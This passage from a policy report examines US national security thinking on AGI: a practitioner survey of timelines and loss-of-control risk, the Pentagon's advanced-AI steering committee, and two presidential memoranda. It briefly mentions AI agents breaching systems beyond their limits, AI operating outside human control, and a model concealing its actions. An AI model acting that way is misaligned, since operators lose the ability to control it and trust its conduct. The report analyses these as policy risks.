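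Respondents' median date for a 50 percent chance of AGI was 2032. Sixty-three percent gave AGI at least even odds by 2032, and 80 percent did by 2035. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's press release on the survey, adds that the median respondent was 90 percent confident of AGI by 2040. The median date for superintelligence was 2038, but twenty respondents said that AGI would never lead to it. In written comments, several respondents rejected both terms. One argued that the government can improve its AI for national security without taking a view on whether AGI is likely.

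Seventeen respondents gave dates in an impossible order, such as a 90 percent date earlier than their 50 percent date. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues kept these respondents' middle dates and dropped their other dates. The mistakes may have been careless, or some experienced officials may not be used to expressing a forecast as a range of probabilities.

Other foreign-policy experts expect AGI later. For *Welcome to 2036*, Aylward, Engelke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 447 geostrategists for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, in late 2025. Their definition of AGI, AI that matches or exceeds people "across any task", was about as strict as the one used in this survey, but only 58 percent of their respondents expected it by 2036. The Atlantic Council survey took place about six months earlier, and roughly half of its respondents were not American, but the main reason for the gap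 is probably that it did not seek out people who work on AI. People who work on AI know more about it, but they are also more likely to have expected a lot from it when they chose the job.

AI researchers have given later dates too, though their answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a large 2023 survey, they gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and the same odds that machines would be able to do every occupation by 2116. These forecasts are 69 years apart, although the two questions describe almost the same achievement. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the one researchers gave in 2022, and progress since the 2023 survey has probably made it earlier still.

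Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that their respondents' dates are close to those of professional forecasters, but they cite only two sources for this. One is a model from the group behind *AI 2027*, a group known for expecting AGI early. The other is a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about "weakly general" AI, a label a system could earn by passing a few specific tests, including one involving a video game. Forecasters who expect that much easier achievement around the respondents' dates would presumably expect full AGI later.

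Respondents were evenly divided on whether reliable warning signs would come before AGI: 39 percent were confident, 39 percent were sceptical, and only 5 percent were very confident. This matters for intelligence agencies, whose job is to give strategic warning. If the sceptics are right, a government that waits for a clear signal before preparing may not get one in time.

### Losing control

Respondents disagreed widely about how likely AI was to operate outside human control within ten years. The median estimate was 33 percent, but about a quarter of them said 15 percent or less, and another quarter said 75 percent or more. Still, 87 percent of respondents put the probability at 10 percent or higher.

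Some of the spread may come from how respondents read the question. The report says it asked about AI that operates outside human control, which could include an agent that breaks its limits for an afternoon before someone shuts it down. The press release says it asked about AI beyond human control "with no way to regain it", which is far worse. A respondent could sensibly give the first a 75 percent chance and the second 5 percent.

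The institute also overstated this result in its publicity. The press release states that 33 percent of respondents expected loss of control, but 33 percent was the median probability that respondents gave for it. At the launch, the lead author said respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, although the typical respondent thought this less likely than not. Busy officials are more likely to read the press release than a report of about ninety pages.

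Respondents thought mass death much less likely. Only 26 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe, which the survey defined as AI killing more than 10 million people before 2050. According to the press release, 40 percent saw at least a 5 percent chance, so the median answer was below 5 percent. A majority put the chance of human extinction from AI in the next 50 years below 1 percent.

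These answers suggest that respondents expected most losses of control to cause far fewer than 10 million deaths. Some imagined a slow loss of oversight instead of a sudden escape. One worried about officials "not fully understanding what all has been outsourced to AI", including which human skills had faded.

Other groups have estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe, but each survey used its own definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the views of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) from almost the same weeks as the practitioner survey. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) gives the definition used in the Delphi study of 272 experts.

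| Survey | What counted as a catastrophe | Period | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | AI kills more than 10 million people | Before 2050 | 26 percent of respondents gave it at least a 10 percent chance |
| Forecasting Research Institute, larger event | More than 10 percent of humanity dies within five years because of AI | By 2050 | Median AI expert: 1 percent if AI progress is slow, 5 percent if it is rapid |
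| Forecasting Research Institute, smaller event | AI causes 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | By 2050 | Median AI expert: 62 percent |
| Delphi study, as reported by Axios | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable intangible harm | 2025 to 2030 | Experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance |

The first two rows are the most useful to compare. The AI experts were asked about the deaths of a tenth of humanity, more than 800 million people, which is about eighty times the practitioners' threshold. The median expert gave this a 5 percent chance if AI progress is rapid, which is roughly what most of the practitioners expected. The median practitioner gave the smaller disaster less than a 5 percent chance. On this measure, the practitioners were less worried about mass death than the AI experts were.

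They were also less worried about extinction than the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 percent of those researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, including people permanently losing power over their future.

Yet in a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, 54 percent saw more benefits than risks in AI and only 9 percent saw more risks, according to Tech Brew (2025). O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), who report the survey in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, conducted it because public debate tends to feature extreme promises and threats from a few powerful voices. Respondents answered in the summer of 2024, before reasoning models appeared. Their answers are compatible with the 2023 survey of researchers, in which nearly half of those who thought good outcomes more likely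 than bad ones also gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely bad ones.

### How much risk they would accept

The survey's best-known result is that 61 percent of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they would accept in exchange for the economic and strategic gains from leading in AI. The largest group, 35 percent, set their limit below 1 percent, while 12 percent would accept a risk of 20 percent or more. Another 24 percent were too uncertain to name a limit.

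Tkeshelashvili and colleagues then compared each respondent's limit with their own estimate of the risk. Only 56 respondents gave usable answers to both questions. Of these, 25 put the risk in a higher range than their limit, nine in the same range and 22 in a lower one. The 61 percent is the 34 people in the first two groups, less than a third of everyone who took the survey.

The nine people whose risk estimate and limit fell in the same range are hard to classify. One range ran from 1 percent to just under 5 percent, so someone who estimated the risk at 1 percent and would accept 4 percent would count towards the 61 percent. Without these nine, the share falls to 45 percent, yet a heading in the report's appendix reads that most experts place the risk "above" their threshold. However, the caption of another chart suggests that the question asked what level of risk would be unacceptable.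 If so, the nine belong with those whose limit had been passed.

On any reading of the results, a substantial number of experienced practitioners thought the United States was taking a bigger risk than it should. That does not settle what a government should do, because an official could think the risk too high and still want the country to continue if they expected a rival to build the same systems with less care.

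Asked directly about speed and safety, 38 percent of respondents wanted a balance, 32 percent leaned towards safety and 29 percent towards speed. The foreword describes this as already "tilted toward caution", but only about three more people leaned towards safety than towards speed. Another question gives better evidence of caution, as only 10 percent would give priority to AI that is both general-purpose and highly autonomous, which is what the leading laboratories are trying to build.

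### Threats and red lines

Respondents mostly worried about what other people might do with AI. Asked to rank the top three AI threats to national security, 72 percent included misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons. Automated disinformation came second with 51 percent. Weaknesses in AI systems' own cybersecurity and people gradually ceding agency to AI tied for third, with 39 percent each. The weapon frame was thus the most common, but a large minority also held the hazard frame. Misuse had an advantage in the ranking because it was a broad category. Everyone also saw the options in the same order, which can favour those near the top.

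Respondents' top concern about warfare was that AI would speed up military decisions beyond what human commanders can handle. This ranked ahead of autonomous weapons and the loss of American superiority. Fifty-four percent thought AI would raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and 7 percent thought it would lower it.

Twenty-five respondents, mostly specialists in weapons of mass destruction, also answered questions about chemical and biological threats. A third of them thought AI was already making biological weapons meaningfully easier to develop, and another 37 percent expected this within two to three years. Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security said at the launch that she found more agreement among these respondents than among people who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience. The security specialists may be underestimating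 how hard it is to grow and spread a pathogen, a point some respondents made. But developers have a reason to play down the danger of their own models.

There was most agreement on nuclear weapons. Nearly everyone, 96 percent, wanted humans to make any decision to use them, and 89 percent opposed letting AI autonomously control the systems that command them. Support for other red lines was weaker:

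| Proposed limit on AI | Support |
|---|---|
| No autonomous military action that could trigger escalation between states | 70 percent |
| No autonomous cyber operations | 67 percent |
| No autonomous escalation of operations | 65 percent |
| No lethal autonomy without human authorisation | 56 percent |
| No use in mass surveillance | 52 percent |

The nuclear position that respondents supported was mostly American policy already, so they gave up little by agreeing with it. Support was 40 points lower for a limit on autonomous weapons, which would rule out systems that the armed forces may want. The question did not cover whether respondents would keep a limit that an enemy had broken.

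The 42 respondents who answered the nuclear questions worried more about accidents than about sabotage or deliberate attack. Sixty-two percent ranked mistaken or ambiguous AI recommendations among the top three risks, and the same share included the tendency to trust a machine too much when time is short. Half were concerned about adding AI to nuclear command systems, while 21 percent viewed it positively.

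Across the whole sample, 61 percent wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, and 10 percent were opposed. NSCAI had rejected a ban on autonomous weapons in 2021, partly because nobody could verify compliance. Although they favored agreements, respondents rated international coordination the least effective way to reduce catastrophic risk. They rated testing models the most effective, followed by technical safeguards.

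### Little confidence in institutions

Most respondents thought the government was too slow to deal with AI threats. When asked about the biggest gaps in American defences, 59 percent chose speed of response, 48 percent chose laws and regulations, and 38 percent chose coordination with companies. One person complained in the written comments that "we are fighting the war of 2023 still." Others wrote that there was no process for turning a warning sign of loss of control into a decision. Cybersecurity Dive's article on the survey highlighted the complaint that the government cannot check what AI companies claim about their products.

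The survey also asked 42 respondents, mostly cybersecurity experts, whether operators could regain control of an AI system that had exceeded its limits in cyberspace. None were highly confident, 28 percent were somewhat confident, and 48 percent said it depended entirely on how people had set the system up.

People who work on AI have some incentive to say that their colleagues neglect it, because this makes their work seem more important. But a survey of a broader group found similar pessimism. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, draws on 362 responses collected for the Council on Foreign Relations between 30 April and 16 June 2026, mostly from the Council's members and partner institutes. Only 5 percent of respondents believed that domestic institutions were keeping pace with AI, and more than 80 percent expected international governance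 of AI to be fragmented in 2035.

That survey is weak evidence of what officials think. Only 12 percent of those who named their sector worked for a national government, and 41 percent of those who gave their age were 65 or older. Age seems to have affected people's answers. Among respondents aged 35 to 49, 61 percent expected only a few countries or companies to be able to build frontier models in 2035, compared with 32 percent of those aged 65 and over. If officials are similarly divided by age, a department's outlook on AI could change simply because its senior staff retire.

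### The sponsor and the timing

The survey's sponsor, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns against superintelligence, and its influence is easiest to see in the choice of questions. According to the foreword, the project aimed to find a "Compton Constant" for AI, an idea promoted by Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute. A sponsor with other interests might have asked how much risk the country should accept from falling behind China.

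Little in the results suggests that the sponsor shaped the answers. Several findings do not help its case, including the low estimates of extinction risk and the near-even split between speed and safety. Recruitment probably introduced more bias than sponsorship did, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to know staff at an institute that studies its risks and to accept an invitation from them. Sixteen people answered in interviews, where they may have felt pressure to sound responsible.

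The survey opened soon after Anthropic restricted a model because of its hacking ability, which may have led respondents to rank misuse higher. It closed six days before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had breached Hugging Face. The report discusses that summer's incidents alongside the survey results, but respondents answered before those incidents became public. The lead author said she was sure the incidents would have influenced the results.

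By November, more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). That survey asked a different group a different question, so it cannot show how much the incidents changed anyone's mind. To measure that, the institute would have to ask the same 111 people its original questions again.

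## The Pentagon's AGI committee and the obstacles inside large organisations

In December 2025, months before the survey's respondents complained that the government had no process for acting on warnings, Congress tried to create part of one. It ordered the Pentagon to form a committee of senior officials by 1 April 2026 to plan for AI more advanced than any yet built, including AGI. There is no public record that the Pentagon met the deadline.

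### From Rounds's bill to Section 1535

Senator Mike Rounds, who had questioned Jim Mitre of RAND about AI that March, introduced the original bill on 31 July 2025. In the House, John Moolenaar proposed something similar in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8* (2025), which called for a Pentagon initiative to study advanced AI and China's pursuit of it. Congress then put a revised version of Rounds's committee into Section 1535 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026. The main changes show up in a comparison of the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025) with the final text, which is available in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025):

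| | Rounds's bill | Section 1535 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
| Subject | AGI | AI more advanced than any existing system, including AGI |
| Definition of AGI | Potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks | None |
| Human control | Ethical and policy guardrails | Ethical, policy and technical guardrails, and a study of how people could override AI |
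| Money | New funding methods, such as purchase commitments and loan guarantees | A broad estimate of the funding, staff and infrastructure needed |
| Meetings | No schedule | At least once every three months |

Rounds's bill mostly treated AGI as something for the Pentagon to adopt and for its enemies to use against it. The final act keeps both concerns but gives more attention to control, including how commanders would supervise advanced AI and whether people could override it. This is the closest the law comes to the hazard frame, though the guardrails must preserve human decision-making only "to the extent practical". The committee's duty to analyse threats covers adversaries' use of AI but does not mention an American system that escapes its operators.

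The deputy secretary of defence is to lead the committee jointly with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. The act also names the second-ranking officers of the armed services and the National Guard, four under secretaries and the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. The defence secretary can add others.

These officials have to forecast which technologies might lead to AGI, assess what rivals are doing, and work out how advanced AI would affect military networks and commanders. They also have to develop a policy for evaluating and adopting such systems, a strategy for governing them, and options for defending against an enemy's use of them. The deputy secretary must send Congress a report by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. The committee's mandate ends on 31 December 2027.

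### What the committee has done

Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public material showing whether the Pentagon had formed the committee on time or held a meeting by 30 June 2026, and no announcement appears to have followed. The act doesn't require the Pentagon to tell anyone, so it may have formed the committee quietly.

Two officials with seats on the committee testified in May 2026. Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer, gave a House subcommittee a long account of the Pentagon's AI work. *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) covered targeting software, drone swarms and data centres but mentioned neither the committee nor AGI. Five days later Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, also mentioned neither in his opening statement to a Senate subcommittee. The hearings were about science and technology budgets,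 so the omissions do not prove that the committee was inactive, but they suggest that neither man considered it one of his main achievements or needs.

In a letter his office published in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), Senator Jim Banks requested a staff briefing within 60 days and suggested questions for the committee. He wanted to know how well the Pentagon could detect AI development in secret Chinese data centres, and whether AI that improves itself could give one country a lasting lead. His questions were more precise than the act's, but they all concerned competition with China, and none was about losing control of an American system.

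Basumallik and colleagues warn that committees like this sometimes exist mainly to show Congress that the department is doing something. If this one started on time, it might meet only three or four times before its report is due. The act gives it no staff or budget, and its members may hand the work to subordinates who can write a report but cannot settle a dispute between the services. Basumallik and colleagues add that the committee could use the eleven months it has left after the report to put its findings into practice, if Congress keeps asking about them.

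### Harrigan's AGI Preparedness Initiative

In June 2026 Representative Pat Harrigan, a Republican from North Carolina, proposed a permanent and much more detailed arrangement. The *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would have Stanley's office run an "AGI Preparedness Initiative". The initiative would define several tiers of AGI by capabilities such as hacking, deception, helping to make biological weapons or building more powerful AI. These definitions would guide intelligence collection and purchasing.

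The office would then run war games about AGI crises and plan how to respond to them, including how to work with AI developers and the companies that own the computers. It would also look for gaps in the Pentagon's legal powers. RAND's researchers recommended something similar after their own games. A separate cell would monitor Chinese progress towards AGI and produce a secret assessment at least once a year.

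Harrigan also wanted the office to decide which AI systems would be a grave threat if an adversary stole them, and to plan how to keep them from spreading. For this work, it would review the Energy Department's rules for nuclear weapons data and might borrow from them. The office would also assess the value of a single, highly secure Pentagon project to build AGI, which revived the USCC's idea as a subject for study.

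The amendment seems to have passed the House in some form. House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* lists a Harrigan amendment to the same office's legal authority among 54 that members adopted together by voice vote, including unrelated ones on corrective helmets for babies and the name of a warship. The one-line summary of Harrigan's amendment mentions tracking Chinese AI and preparing to counter adversaries' AI, but not AGI. He may have revised the text, or the summary may emphasise the part least likely to attract opposition. Either way, the vote is poor evidence that the House had a view on AGI, partly because members had so many amendments to consider. E&E News' *House blocks NDAA wind permitting amendments* reports that the Rules Committee had cleared more than 300 for consideration that week.

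*House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (Williams, 2026) reports that the House passed the whole bill by 216 votes to 212 in July. The text dated 8 December, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), lists no section on the initiative in the part of the bill where Harrigan had placed it. Negotiators may have dropped it or moved some of it to another part.

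### Budgets and requirements

Even an energetic committee would struggle to turn a forecast into a programme. The Pentagon starts preparing each budget about two years before it can spend the money, and plans its spending five years ahead. The committee's report is due just before the president would normally send Congress the budget request for fiscal year 2028, which officials will have largely settled by then. A new programme the committee recommends would therefore usually have to wait for the 2029 budget. The money would arrive in October 2028 at the earliest, twenty months after the report and nine months after the committee ceases to exist.

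The Pentagon can move limited sums sooner, and Stanley testified that his office had cut the time to award some contracts from years to as little as 45 days. But a fast first contract doesn't guarantee lasting funding. According to Washington Technology's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026), complaints about the "valley of death" between a research project and a weapon soldiers can use have persisted through several administrations.

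The Pentagon's way of stating requirements causes a different problem. Before buying a major system, officials traditionally list what it must do, and testers later check it against the list. This works for a lorry or a radar, because the buyer knows roughly what it will be, but nobody can write such a list for AGI. Stanley said the old approach had often produced systems that were "obsolete upon arrival" or solved the wrong problem.

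His main counterexample was Project Maven, which began in 2017 as an attempt to have AI search drone video for threats. Its engineers worked alongside the analysts and changed the software as they learned. By Stanley's account, Maven and a related data system helped American forces strike about 13,000 targets in the 2026 campaign against Iran. Maven was a success with a clear military use, yet in May 2026, nine years after it began, the Pentagon was still turning it into a department-wide "program of record", meaning one with formal requirements and a regular place in the budget.

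Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth has tried to reduce some of these delays. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that he told officials to treat obstacles to data sharing, testing and contracting as operational risks, and set up a team to remove them. Michael told senators that 1.4 million of the department's roughly three million people had used its new generative AI tools within a few months, up from 80,000. The Pentagon can therefore move quickly when a company already sells the product, but faster buying does not help it plan for a system that no company has built.

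### Postings and divided responsibility

Military officers usually change jobs every two or three years, and political appointees often leave just as soon. Stanley is the fourth permanent head of the Pentagon's AI office since it opened in 2022. An official who starts a five-year plan for AGI will probably not be there to finish it or to take the blame if it fails. Section 1535 assigns committee seats to posts rather than to named people, so the committee can survive a change of members, but each new member has to learn the subject.

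The committee includes everyone whose cooperation a plan would need, from the service that would use a system to the comptroller who would find the money. But thirteen officials with other full-time jobs share the responsibility, so each can reasonably expect someone else to take the lead. At the hearing recorded in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities* (2026), Michael said the Pentagon had put Stanley's office and several research and investment bodies under him to reduce duplication. Unlike the committee, this arrangement gives one person more power to act, but it also makes AI planning more dependent on that person's views.

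Other bodies have overlapping tasks. Section 1533 of the same act creates a separate team to assess the AI models that the Pentagon uses. The team has until June 2027 to finish its assessment method and until January 2028 to assess the major systems, by which time the steering committee will have closed. Basumallik and colleagues also note that the section's definition of a major system excludes research systems and those with fewer than 500 users a year. The team therefore might not have to assess a very powerful model that only a few specialists use, and the steering committee's duties do not clearly cover such a model either.

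Responsibility is also divided outside the Pentagon. In October 2026 President Trump named Michael as one of four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House group with no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). If the group and the committee reach different conclusions about AGI, no law determines whose should prevail.

### Secrecy and undefined terms

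Secrecy makes it harder to bring the right people together. The agencies hold classified reports on Chinese AI, while the companies know most about how to build frontier models, and few people have full access to both. At the May hearing, Senator Elissa Slotkin said AI was often complicated to discuss in an unclassified setting and mentioned an earlier classified briefing on the race with China. She wanted more of the debate in public because voters will have to accept the burdens of the race, such as the electricity needed for data centres.

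Some secrecy is necessary, because other countries could use a public list of the signs that American analysts look for to hide their data centres. But if the committee puts its forecasts in the classified annex, outside scientists cannot correct them. Harrigan's proposal could make this problem worse if officials applied nuclear-style rules too broadly.

Another difficulty is that the act doesn't define AGI. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* had to borrow a definition from IBM to explain the provision. IBM's definition requires AI to match people at any task, which is a stricter standard than the one Congress had removed. Committee members could make the same choice without noticing, which would make AGI look further away.

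The act also requires the committee to write a policy for AI "more advanced than any existing" system. Read literally, that wording excludes a model as soon as a company finishes it. Harrigan's tiers would handle this better, because an office can test whether a model can find software flaws unaided without deciding whether it is AGI. His own definition is still loose, because it requires AI to match experts across "a wide variety of domains", and officials could disagree about how many that is.

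### The cost of a false alarm

Saying nothing about AGI can be safer for an official's career even when it is not safer for the country. An official who warns that AGI is two years away and is wrong will have wasted money and lost credibility, whereas one who says nothing and is surprised will have made the same mistake as many others.

The best-known example is David Sencer, head of the US Centers for Disease Control. In 1976 he urged the government to vaccinate the whole population after a new swine flu appeared at an army base. More than 40 million people got the vaccine, some developed a rare nerve disorder, and the epidemic never came. A new administration removed Sencer the following year. His advice may have been reasonable given what he knew, but the outcome made it look foolish.

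No similar case involving AGI is public, so the evidence for this obstacle relies more on inference than the evidence about the budget calendar does. Pressure within the Pentagon could also discourage a different kind of warning. Hegseth promised "a wartime approach to people and policies" that block progress on AI, and under its AI strategy the department accepts imperfect alignment for the sake of speed. An officer who thinks a model needs another three months of testing has good reason to worry about being seen as blocking progress.

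### The Office of Net Assessment

The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, a small office founded in 1973, avoided several of these problems for decades. It compared the long-term strengths and weaknesses of the United States and its rivals. Andrew Marshall, who had come from RAND, ran it until 2015. He could study a question for many years, and his staff did not have to defend a weapons programme. In the early 1990s they argued that precision weapons and computer networks would transform warfare, well before the armed forces had reorganised around them.

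In March 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to close. The Pentagon reassigned the office's staff, and Hegseth asked for a plan to rebuild it around the department's current priorities. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the decision short-sighted. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican who had criticised the office's contracts for years, welcomed it. Grassley had a point, since Pentagon auditors had found poor records of what some contractors delivered. Better supervision of contracts would have fixed the record-keeping while keeping the analysts.

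The office was not a centre of technical knowledge about AI, and it might have been wrong about AGI. But it could have given the steering committee a permanent staff with experience of studying a rival over many years, which the law does not provide. Nine months after the office closed, Congress asked thirteen officials to forecast AI "across multiple time horizons" alongside their other duties. A rebuilt office could do some of this work, but it may find it harder to question the current secretary's priorities if it has to follow them.

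### The case for caution

The Pentagon's slow response to AGI may also reflect sound judgement. Officials have limited time and money, and they face enemies who already have missiles and drones. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's case for using existing AI first is therefore especially strong for the Pentagon. Some obstacles also protect the public. Requirements and tests stop contractors from selling systems that do not work, and annual budgets let Congress refuse to pay for a bad idea.

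A senior Pentagon official who remembered the Strategic Computing Initiative would have had good reason to distrust later predictions of thinking machines. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began the programme in 1983 and spent about $1 billion on it over a decade in pursuit of machine intelligence. DARPA promised self-driving vehicles and a computer assistant for fighter pilots, but the technology fell well short, and the agency shifted much of the effort to faster computers.

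That history is a good argument against building an army around AGI or starting a crash programme to acquire it, but a weaker one against preparing for emergencies, which costs far less. The Pentagon could decide who may disconnect a runaway system from a military network, which company engineers to call, and how to warn Beijing that an attack was not deliberate. These decisions would also be useful if a much less capable system went wrong.

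## Two presidential memoranda on AI and national security

Congress created the Pentagon's committee on advanced AI by law, but a president can direct national security agencies by memorandum. President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) on 24 October 2024, and President Trump replaced it with National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on 5 June 2026. Both memoranda deal with the most capable models available, yet neither public text mentions AGI or loss of control.

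### What the two presidents took AI to be

Biden and Trump used the same legal definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that predict, recommend or decide in pursuit of "human-defined objectives". The definition fits the AI that agencies buy, but it does not account for systems that might acquire other objectives.

In the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Biden called AI an "era-defining technology". He saw little sign that the causes of its recent progress, such as better algorithms and growing investment, were fading. He told agencies that shared, general-purpose systems might take over the work of many separate tools. He mostly treated AI as an asset and warned that the United States could lose its lead, but he also wrote that AI could do harm "even without malicious intent".

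In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump ranked AI "among the most transformative technologies to national security" in American history. He wanted "a decisive and enduring AI advantage", which fits the asset frame. But he did not forecast how AI would develop, and most of his orders are about getting commercial models to soldiers and intelligence officers quickly, which fits the tool frame. The word "safety" does not appear in the memorandum.

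| | NSM-25 (Biden) | NSPM-11 (Trump) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Voluntary tests of companies' models for dangerous abilities | Common methods for testing the systems that agencies use |
| Forbidden uses | Listed in a separate framework | Censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance |
| AI companies | Partners to test and to protect from spies | Partners to buy from and protect, with no power over systems in use |
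| Intelligence agencies | Find foreign threats to American AI | Study foreign AI |
| Nearest approach to loss of control | Tests of what models can do autonomously | Research on controllability |

### Testing, bans and intelligence

Biden made the AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, the main contact for companies that would let the government test their models. The institute had 180 days to seek tests of at least two frontier models before their release. Testers would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, carry out malicious acts autonomously, or automate the development of other dangerous models. The last two abilities matter for loss of control. Biden also told the NSA to develop classified tests of hacking ability, and the Energy Department to develop classified tests for nuclear and radiological risks.

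All but two of the deadlines that Biden set in NSM-25, counting from the date he signed it, fell after Trump took office in January 2025. Trump immediately revoked the executive order that had called for the memorandum. The memorandum itself stayed in force for another sixteen months, but agencies had less reason to hurry.

Trump's memorandum, NSPM-11, is about whether AI works for the agency that uses it. He ordered the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence to produce standard testing methods, and he wanted a test range for national security uses if Congress funds it. The memorandum does not order tests of companies' models for dangers to the public. However, an executive order Trump signed three days earlier covers government access to models before release, so comparing only the two memoranda makes the retreat from Biden's policy look larger than it is.

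Biden put the list of forbidden uses in a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). For example, agencies could not use AI to suppress free speech (Axios, 2024) or to take humans out of actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. They also had to apply minimum safeguards, including testing and human oversight, to "high-impact" uses, though they could grant waivers.

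Trump removed these rules by rescinding NSM-25 and its "associated guidance". The Pentagon's 2022 commitment on nuclear decisions did not depend on them. Trump replaced the rules with an instruction to agencies not to use AI for censorship, ideological bias or "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". The surveillance ban adds little, because agencies already have to obey the law.

Neither president banned autonomous weapons. Trump gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the Pentagon's directive on them. The existing directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but a human doesn't have to approve each attack. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) warned clients that the update could radically change the American approach to AI in war.

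The memoranda also set different priorities for intelligence agencies. Biden wanted them to get better at spotting foreign threats to American AI companies and chip suppliers, and to list the most likely ways a foreign actor could disrupt the supply chain. Trump ordered them to prioritize foreign AI, including chips, models and other governments' AI rules. The agencies had apparently paid too little attention to foreign AI before DeepSeek's release of R1, which came between the two memoranda. Biden's classified annex covered adversaries' use of AI, so the change may be smaller than it appears from the public texts.

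### Controllability and steerability

Trump did address control in technical language. NSPM-11 requires every AI system that national security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". A system is controllable if people can monitor what it does and take "corrective action as needed". People would have lost control of a system that was not controllable in this sense. A system is steerable if people can "shape the internal behavior" of the system so that it pursues the objectives they give it, which is close to what AI researchers call alignment.

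Trump told agencies to prioritize research on all four properties. But he put adoption first among the memorandum's four policies, and his deadlines reflect that order. He gave agencies 120 days to revise their procurement so they could get new models faster, but set no deadline for the research on control. He also did not specify how controllable a system must be or who decides whether it meets that standard.

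The memorandum's definition of an AI incident is narrow too. It covers degraded performance and lost or leaked data, whether the cause is a malfunction or an attack. It doesn't clearly cover an agent that works well and uses its skill to break into someone else's computers, as OpenAI's agents did that summer.

### The Pentagon's strategy and "imperfect alignment"

Trump was following a course that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had set five months earlier. In its AI strategy of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) described military AI as a race and promised an "AI-first" fighting force. Hegseth wanted the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. A new board could waive any requirement not set by law. One of Hegseth's seven leading projects was to develop AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign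 to striking targets.

Under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth states that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", a phrase he does not define. An AI researcher would take it to mean models that do not quite behave as people intend. In a bureaucracy, alignment can also mean agreement between offices and policies, and the strategy's other uses of "align" have that sense. The technical meaning seems more likely because the passage is about fielding AI, but the text does not settle which he meant.

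On either reading, commanders should field a system before everyone is satisfied with it. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* observes that the Pentagon now treats delay as a strategic risk. This view has some merit, because soldiers can discover faults in use that no laboratory would find, and an enemy will not wait. But Hegseth ordered monthly reports on how fast the leading projects deploy AI and no measure of how often it departs from its instructions, so the department may have no figures to show it if imperfect alignment becomes a greater risk than delay.

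The strategy is also hard to reconcile with NSPM-11. By June, the president had ordered agencies to adopt only steerable AI, while the Pentagon was still under orders not to let imperfect alignment slow it down. An official could follow both by accepting a low standard of steerability, which neither document rules out.

### The rule against control by companies

Trump's memorandum, NSPM-11, gives more force to a different kind of control, the government's control over the AI systems its military depends on. It requires agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that "no commercial entity or adversary" can block, disable or degrade such a system. They must also ensure that no one materially changes one without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this or the memorandum's other policies.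 An agency head can make an exception for up to a year but must report it to the White House.

The rule addresses the risk that a company running an AI model on its own computers could cut off a customer in the middle of an operation, which a manufacturer cannot do with a rifle it has already sold. Ukraine faced a similar problem in 2022, when Elon Musk refused to extend his Starlink satellite service to support an attack near Crimea.

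The drawback is that the people who know a model best lose the ability to stop it. If a developer finds that a model already in military use is concealing what it is doing, the developer can warn the Pentagon, but under the rule it should have no way to shut the system down itself. The rule is reasonable if the Pentagon can understand the warning and act on it within hours, but dangerous otherwise.

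### The terms in dispute with Anthropic

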